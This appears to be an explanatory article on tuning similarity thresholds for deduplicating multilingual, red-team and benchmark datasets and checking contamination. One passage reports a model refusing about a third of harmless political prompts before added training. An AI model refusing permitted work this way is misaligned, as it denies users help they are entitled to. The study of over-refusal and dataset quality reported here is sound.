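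The floor is the average similarity of unrelated texts in the two languages. The ceiling is the similarity that a text and its translation can reach. Scores below the floor become 0 and scores above the ceiling become 1.

Take two invented language pairs with the same ceiling of 0.95. In the first, unrelated texts average 0.10, and in the second they average 0.50. A raw score of 0.80 then means different things:

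- First pair: (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.82
- Second pair: (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.67

With a threshold of 0.75 on the rescaled score, the software merges the two texts in the first language pair and keeps them separate in the second. Deduplication software usually accepts only a threshold on the raw score, but the formula also works in reverse:

raw threshold = floor + rescaled threshold × (ceiling − floor)

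This gives a raw threshold of 0.74 for the first language pair and 0.84 for the second. A builder can keep the existing software and run it once for each language pair, using that pair's threshold. Separate thresholds don't help when SemDeDup has put a translation in a different group from the original, because it never compares the two.

Sun and colleagues estimated the floor from up to 10,000 pairs of sentences taken from answers to different questions. For the ceiling, they had a language model translate up to 500 sentences in each direction and used the 90th percentile of the translations' scores. A percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to a few translations that are nearly identical to the original, such as a line of numbers. They also capped the ceiling at 0.98 and kept it at least 0.10 above the floor.

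This choice affects the threshold. Because the ceiling is near the top of the range for translations, about nine in ten true translations get a rescaled score below 1. A threshold close to 1 would miss most of them. The floor is an average, so many unrelated pairs score above it, and a rescaled score of 0.10 may still be ordinary for such a pair.

With LaBSE, the encoder that Sun and colleagues used, floors differed less than in the invented example. For reasoning about yes-or-no questions, the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 over the 21 language pairs, and the ceilings from 0.912 to 0.968. With the average ceiling of 0.944, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.82 at the lowest floor and 0.74 at the highest, which is enough to change the decision for some pairs but not most. All seven languages are widely used, so the range is weak evidence about languages such as Khmer or Yoruba.

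The floor also depends on the kind of text. For science problems, the same encoder gave floors between 0.292 and 0.352, and every ceiling reached the cap. Builders therefore need to estimate both the floor and the ceiling on their own data. In a red-team dataset, two requests about different crimes may share a lot of vocabulary, so a floor taken from general web text would be too low.

The choice of translator seems to matter less. Sun and colleagues first used a Claude model to translate the text, some of which also came from Claude models. When they switched to a Mistral model, no ceiling moved by more than 0.013. But both translators handle the seven languages reasonably well. In a language that models translate badly, some translations will differ in meaning from the original, so the estimated ceiling will probably be too low, the rescaled scores too high, and false merges more frequent.

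### Setting the threshold from human judgments

Rescaling shows where a score falls between unrelated texts and translations, but someone still has to set the threshold. Sun and colleagues point out that a middle value such as 0.60 may not mean the same thing in two language pairs. The most direct way to find out what it means for each pair is to ask people.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, did this for six English encoders. He used a public collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.80 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. For each encoder, he then fitted an increasing function that turns the cosine into an estimate of the human rating. The simplest one he tried is an S-shaped curve:

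g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here s is the cosine, and a and b are numbers fitted to the rated pairs. The number a determines how steeply the curve rises, and a and b together determine where the middle of the scale falls.

The table shows the results of applying a threshold of 0.80 to 1,379 new pairs. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people had also rated at least 0.80.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted, raw score | Precision, raw score | Precision, calibrated score |
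|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at least 0.80, so with e5-base and gte-base the raw threshold accepted more than three times as many pairs as it should have. Calibration fixed this by making the threshold stricter. It applies an increasing function to the scores, which keeps the pairs in the same order, so a calibrated threshold of 0.80 is equivalent to a higher raw threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more true matches, and Tacheny did not report how many.

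The calibrated scores were accurate only for the kind of rating used to fit them. They were too low on two other collections, where people had rated how related two sentences were. For all-mpnet, the average distance between scores and ratings on one of these collections rose from 0.041 to about 0.11 after calibration. A builder who wants to know whether two prompts make the same request should therefore collect judgments on that question rather than borrow ratings of general similarity. All the pairs were in English, so these results also don't show whether one curve would fit several languages.

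When the detector only needs a yes-or-no decision, builders can skip the curve and choose a threshold directly from labelled pairs. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) describes how to do this for Hebrew. Annotators judged whether pairs of short questions about a sentence had the same meaning. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and calculated two quantities for each. One was precision, P, here the share of accepted pairs that annotators had judged equivalent. The other was recall, R, the share of equivalent pairs that the threshold accepted. They combined them as

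F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The widely used F1 score sets β = 1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. A smaller β gives more weight to precision. The researchers chose β = 0.5 because they wanted to be sure of the matches they accepted, and arrived at a threshold of 0.78, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.70. In deduplication, low precision means false merges and low recall means missed duplicates. A builder about to delete items would also want a β below 1, while someone checking for contamination would normally want one above 1.

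The precision in a labelled sample can be far from the precision in the dataset. Suppose half the pairs in the Hebrew sample were equivalent. A precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.70 then mean that the threshold wrongly accepted about 2.9 percent of the pairs that were not equivalent. In a dataset where only one compared pair in 100 is a duplicate, the same error rate gives

0.70 × 1 / (0.70 × 1 + 0.029 × 99) ≈ 0.20

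Four out of five merges would be false. In practice the share would probably be lower, since most pairs in a dataset have much less in common than the pairs people select for labelling. Even so, it is safer to run the detector on the real data first and then, for each language pair, label a sample of the pairs that score near the proposed threshold.

A threshold chosen by checking one language can also find no matches in others. *mR3* (2025) introduces a set of multilingual reward models (models that score other models' answers). To remove test questions that occurred in two collections of exam questions, its developers embedded each question together with its answer options, because many questions consist of little more than "which of the following is correct". After looking at matches in Chinese, they chose a threshold of 0.70, deliberately low so that they would miss few duplicates. For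 some language pairs, such as Italian and Chinese, no pair of questions reached 0.70, so they removed the 20 closest matches instead.

That was a reasonable precaution for a contamination check, where deleting a few clean questions does little harm. But a fixed number of matches doesn't reflect how many duplicates there are. If two languages share 200 questions, the check misses at least 180, and if they share none, it deletes up to 20 good ones. A separate threshold for each language pair, based on that pair's floor and ceiling, would have let the number of matches vary.

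Published thresholds are a poor substitute for this testing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) suggests 0.5 to 0.6 for programming problems, below the 0.70 for exam questions and the 0.78 for Hebrew. The three projects differed in text, encoder and purpose, any of which could explain the gap.

### Errors that no threshold can fix

Rescaling and calibration don't change how text pairs rank within a language pair. If a false match scores higher than a true translation, as can happen when two different requests share most of their wording, every threshold that merges the translation also merges the false match. Switching to another encoder may help with particular pairs, since encoders sometimes rank pairs differently. When Tacheny used two encoders to rank two sentence pairs by similarity, the rankings were opposite in 8.0 to 14.8 percent of cases, depending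 on the encoders.

Rescaling also can't create a distinction that the encoder fails to make. Suppose unrelated texts average 0.40 in some language pair and the ceiling is only 0.55. The formula then stretches an interval of 0.15 over the whole scale, so a chance difference of 0.05 in the raw score becomes 0.33. The rescaled scores look like those for any other language pair, but they are mostly noise. It therefore makes sense to report the floor and ceiling next to the threshold, so that others can see where the interval between them was narrow.

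An encoder is working correctly when it gives a dialect rewrite a high similarity score, because the two texts mean the same thing. Estimating a ceiling from dialect rewrites would only make the software merge them more reliably. If dialects should count separately, builders need to identify the variety of each text and merge only within a variety.

Such labels may be fairly easy to get. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal states of nine language models to tell whether a reasoning problem was in standard or African American English, and it was right at least 99 percent of the time. However, the texts were parallel versions of formal problems, and the classifier had to choose between only two varieties. Short prompts from users, who often mix varieties, will be harder to label. Wrong labels will again cause dialect versions to be removed, or cause repeats within one variety to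 be kept.

### Translating first or adapting the encoder

If an encoder can't tell translations from unrelated texts in some language, one option is to translate the texts into English before comparing them. In a 2024 study of deduplication in several languages, translating everything into English and using an English encoder gave an F1 score of 82 percent, while embedding the original texts with a multilingual encoder gave 60 percent. The advantage of translation was greatest in less widely used languages. Rules based on knowledge of the subject raised the score to as much as 89 percent. Multilingual encoders have changed a lot since then, so translation may no longer be better, but it is easy to test.

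Translation adds errors and probably removes most traces of dialect, because translation systems tend to turn every variety into standard English. Removing dialect suits a count of distinct requests, but to measure language coverage, builders would have to keep the original text and its language label and use the English version only to find matches.

The other option is to train the encoder on the language it handles badly. Unlike a new threshold, this can change how pairs rank by similarity. Navasardyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues tried this for Armenian in *Less is More* (2026). They used an open model to translate the titles and texts of English Reddit posts into Armenian, then trained the encoder multilingual-e5-base to match each title with its own text. The translations were poor. Correcting a sample of 100 pairs took about 70 edits per 100 words.

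Even so, 10,000 such pairs made a clear difference. The table shows results on two tests. The first measures the percentage of 185 Armenian queries for which the encoder ranked the right document among its top 20 results. The second compares the encoder's ranking of sentence pairs with the human ranking, on a scale where 100 means the same order.

| Encoder | Finding documents, before | After | Ranking sentence pairs, before | After |
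|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-base | 58.15 | 79.35 | 66.19 | 70.84 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 50.00 | 65.22 | 59.68 | 65.53 |

The second test is closer to deduplication, and the gains on it were much smaller. Tacheny's six encoders scored between 81 and 86 on an English version of the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the encoders and the selection of pairs were different, but even after training, both encoders in the table seem to rank Armenian pairs considerably worse than good encoders rank English ones.

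Training on a million pairs instead of 10,000 lowered multilingual-e5-base's score on the ranking test to 69.04. It raised EmbeddingGemma's score to 70.91, after Navasardyan and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the original ones. The 10,000-pair recipe also worked for Georgian, where multilingual-e5-base rose from 71.02 to 76.22 on a collection of standard tests.

None of these tests measured false merges or missed duplicates. False merges are a risk because a title and its post are related but don't have the same content. An encoder that learns to put them close together may do the same with two different questions about the same subject, which the detector could then merge.

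Training can also bring dialects closer to the standard language without using any dialect text. Srivastava and Chiang continued training Llama-2-7B on standard text with random spelling errors. The average similarity between standard and dialect versions rose from 0.783 to 0.902 for German and from 0.858 to 0.930 for Italian. With a threshold of 0.90, a detector would keep the average dialect pair separate before this training and merge it afterward in both languages. This helps when counting requests but hurts when counting dialects. Unrelated sentences may also have moved closer together.

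Meyer and Buys tried to spread the crowded representations out by adding a penalty for high similarity between tokens while training models further on ten African languages. Average similarity in the final layer fell by between 0.18 and 0.69, depending on the model, but the larger models became only slightly better at answering questions in those languages. A lower floor therefore does not by itself show that an encoder understands a language better.

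Any such training changes the scores that the encoder gives to translations, dialect versions and unrelated texts. A threshold chosen for the original encoder no longer applies, so builders have to measure the floor and ceiling and label pairs again before they use the retrained encoder.

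## Testing the detector on topics, templates and opposite requests

A threshold that works for a language on average can still be wrong for some topics. Alignment datasets contain many pairs of different requests that can score as high as true duplicates. The two requests may come from a field with its own vocabulary, share a template that supplies most of their words, or differ only by a small edit that makes one ask for the opposite of the other.

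### Vocabulary shared across a field

In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe a cybersecurity chat model they built at Cisco. They searched widely used training datasets for questions from standard tests by looking for items with similar embeddings, and found that security texts tend to score high against each other by default. They suggest that the encoder scores texts as similar because they share technical terms, even when their content differs, and that it may have been trained on too little security text to learn finer distinctions. One match paired a test question about how to prevent SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, with a training prompt that asked for a short article on why programs should check user input.

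To reduce false matches, they raised the threshold to 0.8 and had a language model judge a subset of the remaining matches. The table shows the percentage of test questions with a match in a training dataset.

| Test | Training dataset | Flagged by similarity | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Tülu 3 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| CTIBench-MCQA (security) | Tülu 3 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
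| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Tülu 3 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Tülu 3 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Open-Platypus | 99.8 | 91.0 |

On CyberMetric-500, the embeddings flagged 140 of the 500 questions and the judge confirmed 3. The gap may overstate the number of false matches, because the judge did not see every match. On Open-Platypus, which its makers say contains problems from MATH, the judge confirmed nearly all the matches, so it does not simply reject everything.

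The problem also occurs in school mathematics, where exercises resemble one another so much that four in five had a match above the threshold, even at 0.8. The results of the two security tests differ by a factor of seven, so a builder can't predict the number of false matches from a broad topic label.

The same thing happens between items in a single dataset. *CREDENCE* (2026), a fact-checking project, measured what share of the claims extracted from a text were redundant and chose a threshold of 0.92. Lowering it to 0.80 raised that share by 10 to 11 points, largely because the detector matched different facts about the same person, such as a birth date and the start of a reign. Raising it to 0.95 made the detector miss true paraphrases, such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y", which scored about 0.93 to 0.95, so the range of usable thresholds is narrow.

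Builders can treat a field like a language pair and measure its floor on pairs of different requests within the field. Suppose random pairs average 0.40, pairs of different security requests average 0.65, and the ceiling is 0.95 for both. A raw score of 0.80 then becomes 0.73 on the general scale but 0.50 on the security scale. With a rescaled threshold of 0.70, the software would merge the pair if it used the general floor but keep the two requests separate if it used the security floor.

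### Templates

Red-team datasets and synthetic preference datasets often place many requests in one standard set of instructions. The effect on MinHash is easy to calculate. If a template of T words comes before two requests of r words each, and the requests have no 3-grams in common, the Jaccard index is

J = (T − 2) / (T − 2 + 2r)

For a 50-word template and 5-word requests, the Jaccard index is 48/58, or 0.83. Such a pair almost certainly becomes a candidate under the settings of Lee and colleagues. The slower check would also confirm it as a duplicate, because only 5 of the 55 words differ. MinHash would therefore merge a question about landlords with a question about knives. For a 10-word template and 10-word requests, the index is 0.29 and the pair stays separate.

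*Fine-T2I* used embeddings because its prompts, which a language model wrote, often combined similar sentence patterns with different details. Comparing their wording might have removed prompts with different meanings. The embedding comparison deleted about 39 million of the 44.8 million prompts. Many were probably real repeats, since the model wrote them from a limited set of categories and styles, but the reduction doesn't show how many. The encoder came from the all-MiniLM family. In Tacheny's test, the encoder with that name accepted, at the same threshold, many pairs that were less similar.

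Embeddings don't remove the template problem. *PHANTOM* (2026), a red-team dataset for models that read images, excluded two groups of prompts from its redundancy figure because their shared instruction template would have given them similarity scores of about 100 percent.

The simplest solution is to remove the templates and compare only the requests. This works if the builder generated the prompts and kept a record of the parts. For collected prompts, software can look for long runs of words that occur in many items and leave those runs out of the comparison. Builders who also want to count templates, for example to show how many styles of attack a dataset covers, need a separate count. Otherwise one request in fifty templates could produce the same total as fifty requests in one template.

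### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word, while a good paraphrase may change nearly all of them. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared negations with paraphrases using ten encoders, and gives scores from nine of them for the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." The negation's similarity to the original was between 0.93 and 0.97, while a paraphrase that people had rated as almost identical in meaning scored between 0.82 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.90, deduplication would merge the sentence with its negation under all nine encoders, but with the paraphrase under only three.

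Across many sentences, when people had rated two sentences as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), the first scored closer to its own negation than to the second in 51.57 percent of cases. When the rating was above 0.8, the second sentence was closer in 77.25 percent of cases. Encoders therefore capture some of the difference a negation makes, but too little for a threshold to detect negations reliably.

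In an audit from August 2026, Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. The test starts from 20 short texts, half of them for judging whether two hypotheses are the same and half for judging whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each text has four variants. Two keep the original decision and two reverse it, and each of these comes once in close wording and once in distant wording. For the invented instruction "Never give the tenant's address to callers", the variants might be:

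| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | "Never give the tenant's address to any callers." | "Keep where the renter lives private when people phone." |
| **Opposite decision** | "Always give the tenant's address to callers." | "If someone phones, tell them where the renter lives." |

Frias uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the scores separate the two rows. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-decision pair scores higher than a randomly chosen opposite-decision pair, with ties counted as half. Suppose two same-decision pairs score 0.90 and 0.70, and two opposite-decision pairs score 0.80 and 0.60. The same-decision pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every opposite-decision pair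 scores higher than every same-decision pair.

The results depend heavily on which cells are compared:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Opposite decision in close wording against same decision in distant wording | 0.000 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Opposite against same decision, with wording equally close | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Reversals against paraphrases in close wording, two strongest encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |
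| Close against distant wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The 18 cases are nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. The top row shows what a builder would probably get from a test that didn't hold wording equal, because people tend to reverse a sentence by changing a word and paraphrase it by rewriting the whole sentence. Such a test makes encoders seem to treat opposites as closer in meaning than paraphrases. With wording held equal, the best encoders distinguish reversals from paraphrases fairly well, and the worst do no better than chance.

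A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. The best threshold for pairs with similar wording differed from the best one for pairs with dissimilar wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264, and a dataset contains both kinds. Frias also tried five thresholds from real software, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-decision and opposite-decision pairs. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and its median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

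The audit included a redundancy filter from LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. By default, the filter removes texts whose similarity to another text scores above 0.95. On the test pairs, it dropped the disagreeing document 20 to 90 percent of the time. A dataset builder who used it would lose one side of many contrasts and could not tell from the total.

Some changes in meaning may be harder to detect than negation. Frias tested a working system that should flag rewritten instructions when their meaning changes. At its threshold of 0.60, it flagged none of 56 altered instructions, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. AUROC was lowest for changed quantities and weakened obligations (such as "must" becoming "should"), at 0.000 to 0.160, compared with about 0.44 for negations.

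Adding a measure of word overlap to the decision seemed to help on the pairs Frias already had, where balanced accuracy was 0.750, but it fell to 0.533 on pairs from a separate writing session. Replacing the encoder with a model trained to recognise contradictions also did no better than chance on the pairs from the separate session.

The tests are small, with only ten pairs per cell in each task. One annotator labelled all the pairs, and one language model generated them in a single style of short software and clinical instructions. Most of the confidence intervals for individual encoders and types of wording include chance performance. The audit is good evidence that close wording can make a detector miss a reversal, but its percentages aren't a reliable estimate of how many reversals a particular dataset has lost.

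Length makes the problem worse. In a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" gave a score of 0.96 against the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. That is only one example, but Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, found a similar pattern across many sentences. They inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places and measured how much the two distributions of scores overlapped, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With the multilingual encoder LaBSE, the overlap was 0.36 for short English web sentences and 0.56 for web sentences of all lengths. The random placement often produced bad grammar, which may account for part of the change in scores. Their method is still a useful model for a test because it compares an edit that changes the meaning with a harmless edit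 of the same size.

### Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes

Some safety datasets deliberately pair harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones. According to *Membrane* (2026), this is the established way to test whether a model refuses too much, and the widely used tests XSTest and OR-Bench rely on it.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show what these pairs can contribute to training. They wanted the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. They generated a harmless counterpart for harmful prompts, on the same topic but with a different intent, and added 4,986 of these to the training data. They then tested the model on 1,539 other pairs:

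| Refused by the model | Without harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful prompts | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts, but it also refused about 64 fewer harmful ones. Part of the gain may come from overlap between the training and test prompts, which the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates.

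They did not test the effect of deduplication, but a detector that treats a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart as duplicates would delete one of them. SemDeDup can keep the harmful prompt in one group and the harmless prompt in another, so the dataset may lose harmless prompts on some topics and harmful ones on others. The total would fall, and the software would record the deleted prompts as redundant.

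Most such datasets already label each prompt as harmful or harmless. The easiest protection is to let the software merge two prompts only if they have the same label. This doesn't protect opposite requests that share a label, such as harmless questions about how to lower and how to raise blood pressure. For those, builders need to check high-scoring pairs by hand or with a model judge before deleting anything.

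### Redundancy that is real

These errors are no reason to skip deduplication, because repeated items can make results look more certain than they are. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harm queries by comparing overlapping runs of eight characters. At a Jaccard index of 0.80, they found 38 redundant queries, leaving 162. A confidence interval calculated as if all 200 were independent is therefore too narrow, by a factor of

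√(200 / 162) = 1.11

For a rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent interval would widen from about 6.9 points either side to 7.7.

This factor suits an average that counts each group of near-duplicates once. The plain average over all 200 queries can be less precise, because the groups are uneven. The largest has 12 queries, and the next two have 9 and 7. If a model always responded in the same way to every query in a group, the precision would match that of

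200² / 486 ≈ 82

independent queries, where 486 is the sum of the squared group sizes. The interval would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The right factor for the plain average lies somewhere between 1 and 1.56, depending on how similar the responses within a group are. Large groups also give their subject extra weight, which will shift the average if models respond differently to that subject.

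All 38 redundant queries came from one of the four sources, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. A count of shared characters can't distinguish a repeated question from two questions about the same long passage, so someone would have to read the groups to be sure. Only ten groups contain more than one query, so this wouldn't take long.

Sorting matches by source can also show whether a template produced them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined descriptions of software tools that language models can call. In a sample of 2,756 real tools, 2.8 percent were redundant at a threshold of 0.70. Every match was between tools on the same server, typically "list", "get" and "create" tools for the same kind of object. These do different things, so a builder counting functions would treat the matches as false merges. In BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, 16.7 percent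 were redundant at the same threshold. Nearly all of that came from matches between separate tasks, which suggests real repetition, but the figure fell to 2.7 percent at a threshold of 0.90.

The choice of threshold matters even more for the red-team dataset AdvBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that about 11 percent of AdvBench items were unique at a threshold of 0.85, and 85 percent at 0.99.

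### A short test set

Builders can check for all of these errors with a few dozen pairs for each major topic. The examples below are suitable when the diversity figure is a count of requests.

| What the pair tests | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | "How do I reset my router's password?" / "How do I update my router's software?" | separate |
| Shared template | the dataset's longest template with two unrelated requests | separate |
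| Different templates | one request in two templates | merged |
| Reversal | "List foods my dog can eat." / "List foods my dog can't eat." | separate |
| Changed quantity | "Plan a 3-day walk in Wales." / "Plan a 30-day walk in Wales." | separate |
| Weakened obligation | "Write a rule that tenants must give notice." / "Write a rule that tenants should give notice." | separate |
| Harmless edit of the same size | "List foods my dog can eat." / "List the foods my dog can eat." | merged |
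| Paraphrase in new words | "List foods my dog can eat." / "What is safe to feed a dog?" | merged |
| Harmful and harmless twins | "How do I open my neighbour's lock without a key?" / "How do I open my own lock without a key?" | separate |

The pairs should go through the whole procedure, including any grouping step. It is best to report the error rate for each row separately. A detector that merges everything or nothing still gets all the "merged" or all the "separate" rows right, so a single accuracy figure could hide either problem.

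Ten pairs per row can reveal a serious fault but can't rule one out. If the software makes no errors on ten pairs, the 95 percent upper limit on its true error rate is still 26 percent. With no errors on 50 pairs, the limit is about 6 percent. Someone other than the person who chose the threshold should write some of the pairs, because Frias's repair worked on familiar pairs and failed on new ones.

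## Running a contamination check and reading its result

In a contamination check, the software has to find duplicates of perhaps a few hundred test items among what may be millions of training texts, and nearly all the pairs it compares are unrelated. A thorough check has four steps:

1. Search the training data for runs of words or characters from each test item.
2. For each test item, retrieve the training texts with the most similar embeddings, even if their scores are low.
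3. Have a model or a person read the retrieved pairs and decide which are duplicates.
4. Estimate how many duplicates the search missed.

For string matching, containment is a better measure than the Jaccard index. If A is the set of n-grams in the test item and B the set in a training text, then

containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A question with 20 n-grams that appears word for word in a document with 1,000 has a containment of 1, but a Jaccard index of only 0.02.

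Builders can test a contamination scan by planting known duplicates. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts and answers in Russian and English, and reports a scan run after test items were put back into the training data. Full copies had a containment of 1.000, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off had at least 0.70. Planted paraphrases and translations would make a harder test.

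In the retrieval step, taking a fixed number of neighbours is better than setting a threshold. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes small language models for robots, sends only pairs that score above 0.8 to a judge model and then to human reviewers. This saves work, but neither the judge model nor the reviewers see a duplicate that scores 0.7.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark test items. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes a reworded version of the same task, a more general task, and a task that looks different but needs the same algorithm.

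They embedded 1 percent of the data from the first stage of training and all of the data from the later stages, about 260 GB of text. They concentrated on two programming tests, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems). For each problem, they took the 100 most similar texts from each of five training datasets. A Gemini model judged the pairs, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

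Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate in only 28.4 percent of cases, so a search that checked only the closest match would have missed most of the affected problems. At least 49.5 percent of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word in one dataset, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, the highest similarity was about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates.

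Spiesberger and colleagues then applied the cleaning methods that AI companies have published to the confirmed pairs. The best one, OpenAI's search for matching 50-character strings, which it used for GPT-4, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent, respectively. A code encoder with a fixed threshold of 0.8 removed 0.20 percent of the MBPP pairs.

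The embedding search found these duplicates because it ranked the training texts and a judge read the top of the list. A fixed threshold or a string match would have missed most of them. The comparison is biased toward embeddings, since every confirmed pair came from an embedding search, and it doesn't show how many duplicates that search missed.

The broad definition also matters. The table sorts the confirmed pairs by type of duplicate, using all the CodeForces pairs and a sample of the MBPP pairs.

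| Kind of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word-for-word copy | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary task with the same solution method | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

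Only the pairs in the top four rows contain the same task, and they make up 27 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs. A builder counting requests would keep the items in the other pairs separate. Including those pairs makes sense for a contamination check, but the share of CodeForces problems whose own text leaked in some form is probably well below 75.9 percent.

### Errors made by the judge

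Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first judge's verdicts with their own labels on 190 pairs. The judge accepted as duplicates at least 96 percent of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of any type of non-duplicate.

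They conclude that their counts are lower bounds, because the judge missed duplicates and the search stopped at 100 matches per dataset. But wrongly accepted pairs push the counts up, and a count of problems with at least one duplicate is very sensitive to them. Suppose a judge reads 500 pairs for each problem and wrongly accepts one pair in 500. The share of problems with at least one false duplicate would be

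1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A sample of 190 pairs is too small to measure an error rate that low. The stronger model's recheck probably removed many false duplicates, but the published error rates apply only to the first judge.

Occasional errors can't explain the whole result, though. They would very rarely fall on a problem's closest match, yet that match was a duplicate for 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems. For MBPP, the judge accepted about 40 percent of a random sample of high-ranking pairs, far more than its error rate would produce. Duplicates therefore seem to be common, but the exact figure of 75.9 percent is less certain.

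Smaller models can do some of the judging more cheaply. Spiesberger and colleagues trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on the judge's MBPP labels. On new pairs, a quarter of which were duplicates, the model had 97.7 percent precision and 89.3 percent recall. If only one pair in 100 were a duplicate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 56 percent, so someone would still need to check the pairs it labels as duplicates.

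### Estimating what a threshold misses

The share of pairs that the judge labeled as duplicates rose with similarity. It was below 1 percent for pairs scoring under about 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. But far more pairs have low scores, so most duplicates can still fall below a threshold of 0.8.

To estimate how many, a builder can judge a random sample from each range of scores and multiply the share of duplicates by the number of pairs in that range. Here is an invented example:

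| Similarity | Pairs | Duplicates among 100 judged | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.8 would catch 70 of an estimated 1,470 duplicates, or about 5 percent. The zero in the bottom row is weak evidence that no duplicates score below 0.4. With none in a sample of 100, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent, or 30,000 pairs. Planted duplicates are more useful for that range because they show how often a known paraphrase or translation falls in it.

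### What duplicates do to test scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates to see how much scores would rise. About 40 percent of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1 percent by similarity were duplicates, so they estimated that 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given test problem (0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

To apply this rate to MuSR, they split its 250 mysteries into halves, generated four altered versions of each mystery in one half, and put these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000. The table shows accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training set, after ten passes through the data.

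| Model | Trained without duplicates | Trained with duplicates of the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The gains were 10 to 11 points on mysteries that the models had not seen in any form, and 13 to 17 points on the half with duplicates. Olmo's result is the least secure, since its two versions scored the same after five passes and the one trained without duplicates then got worse. Duplicates also made up a large share of the training set, 5 percent, because every mystery in one half had them.

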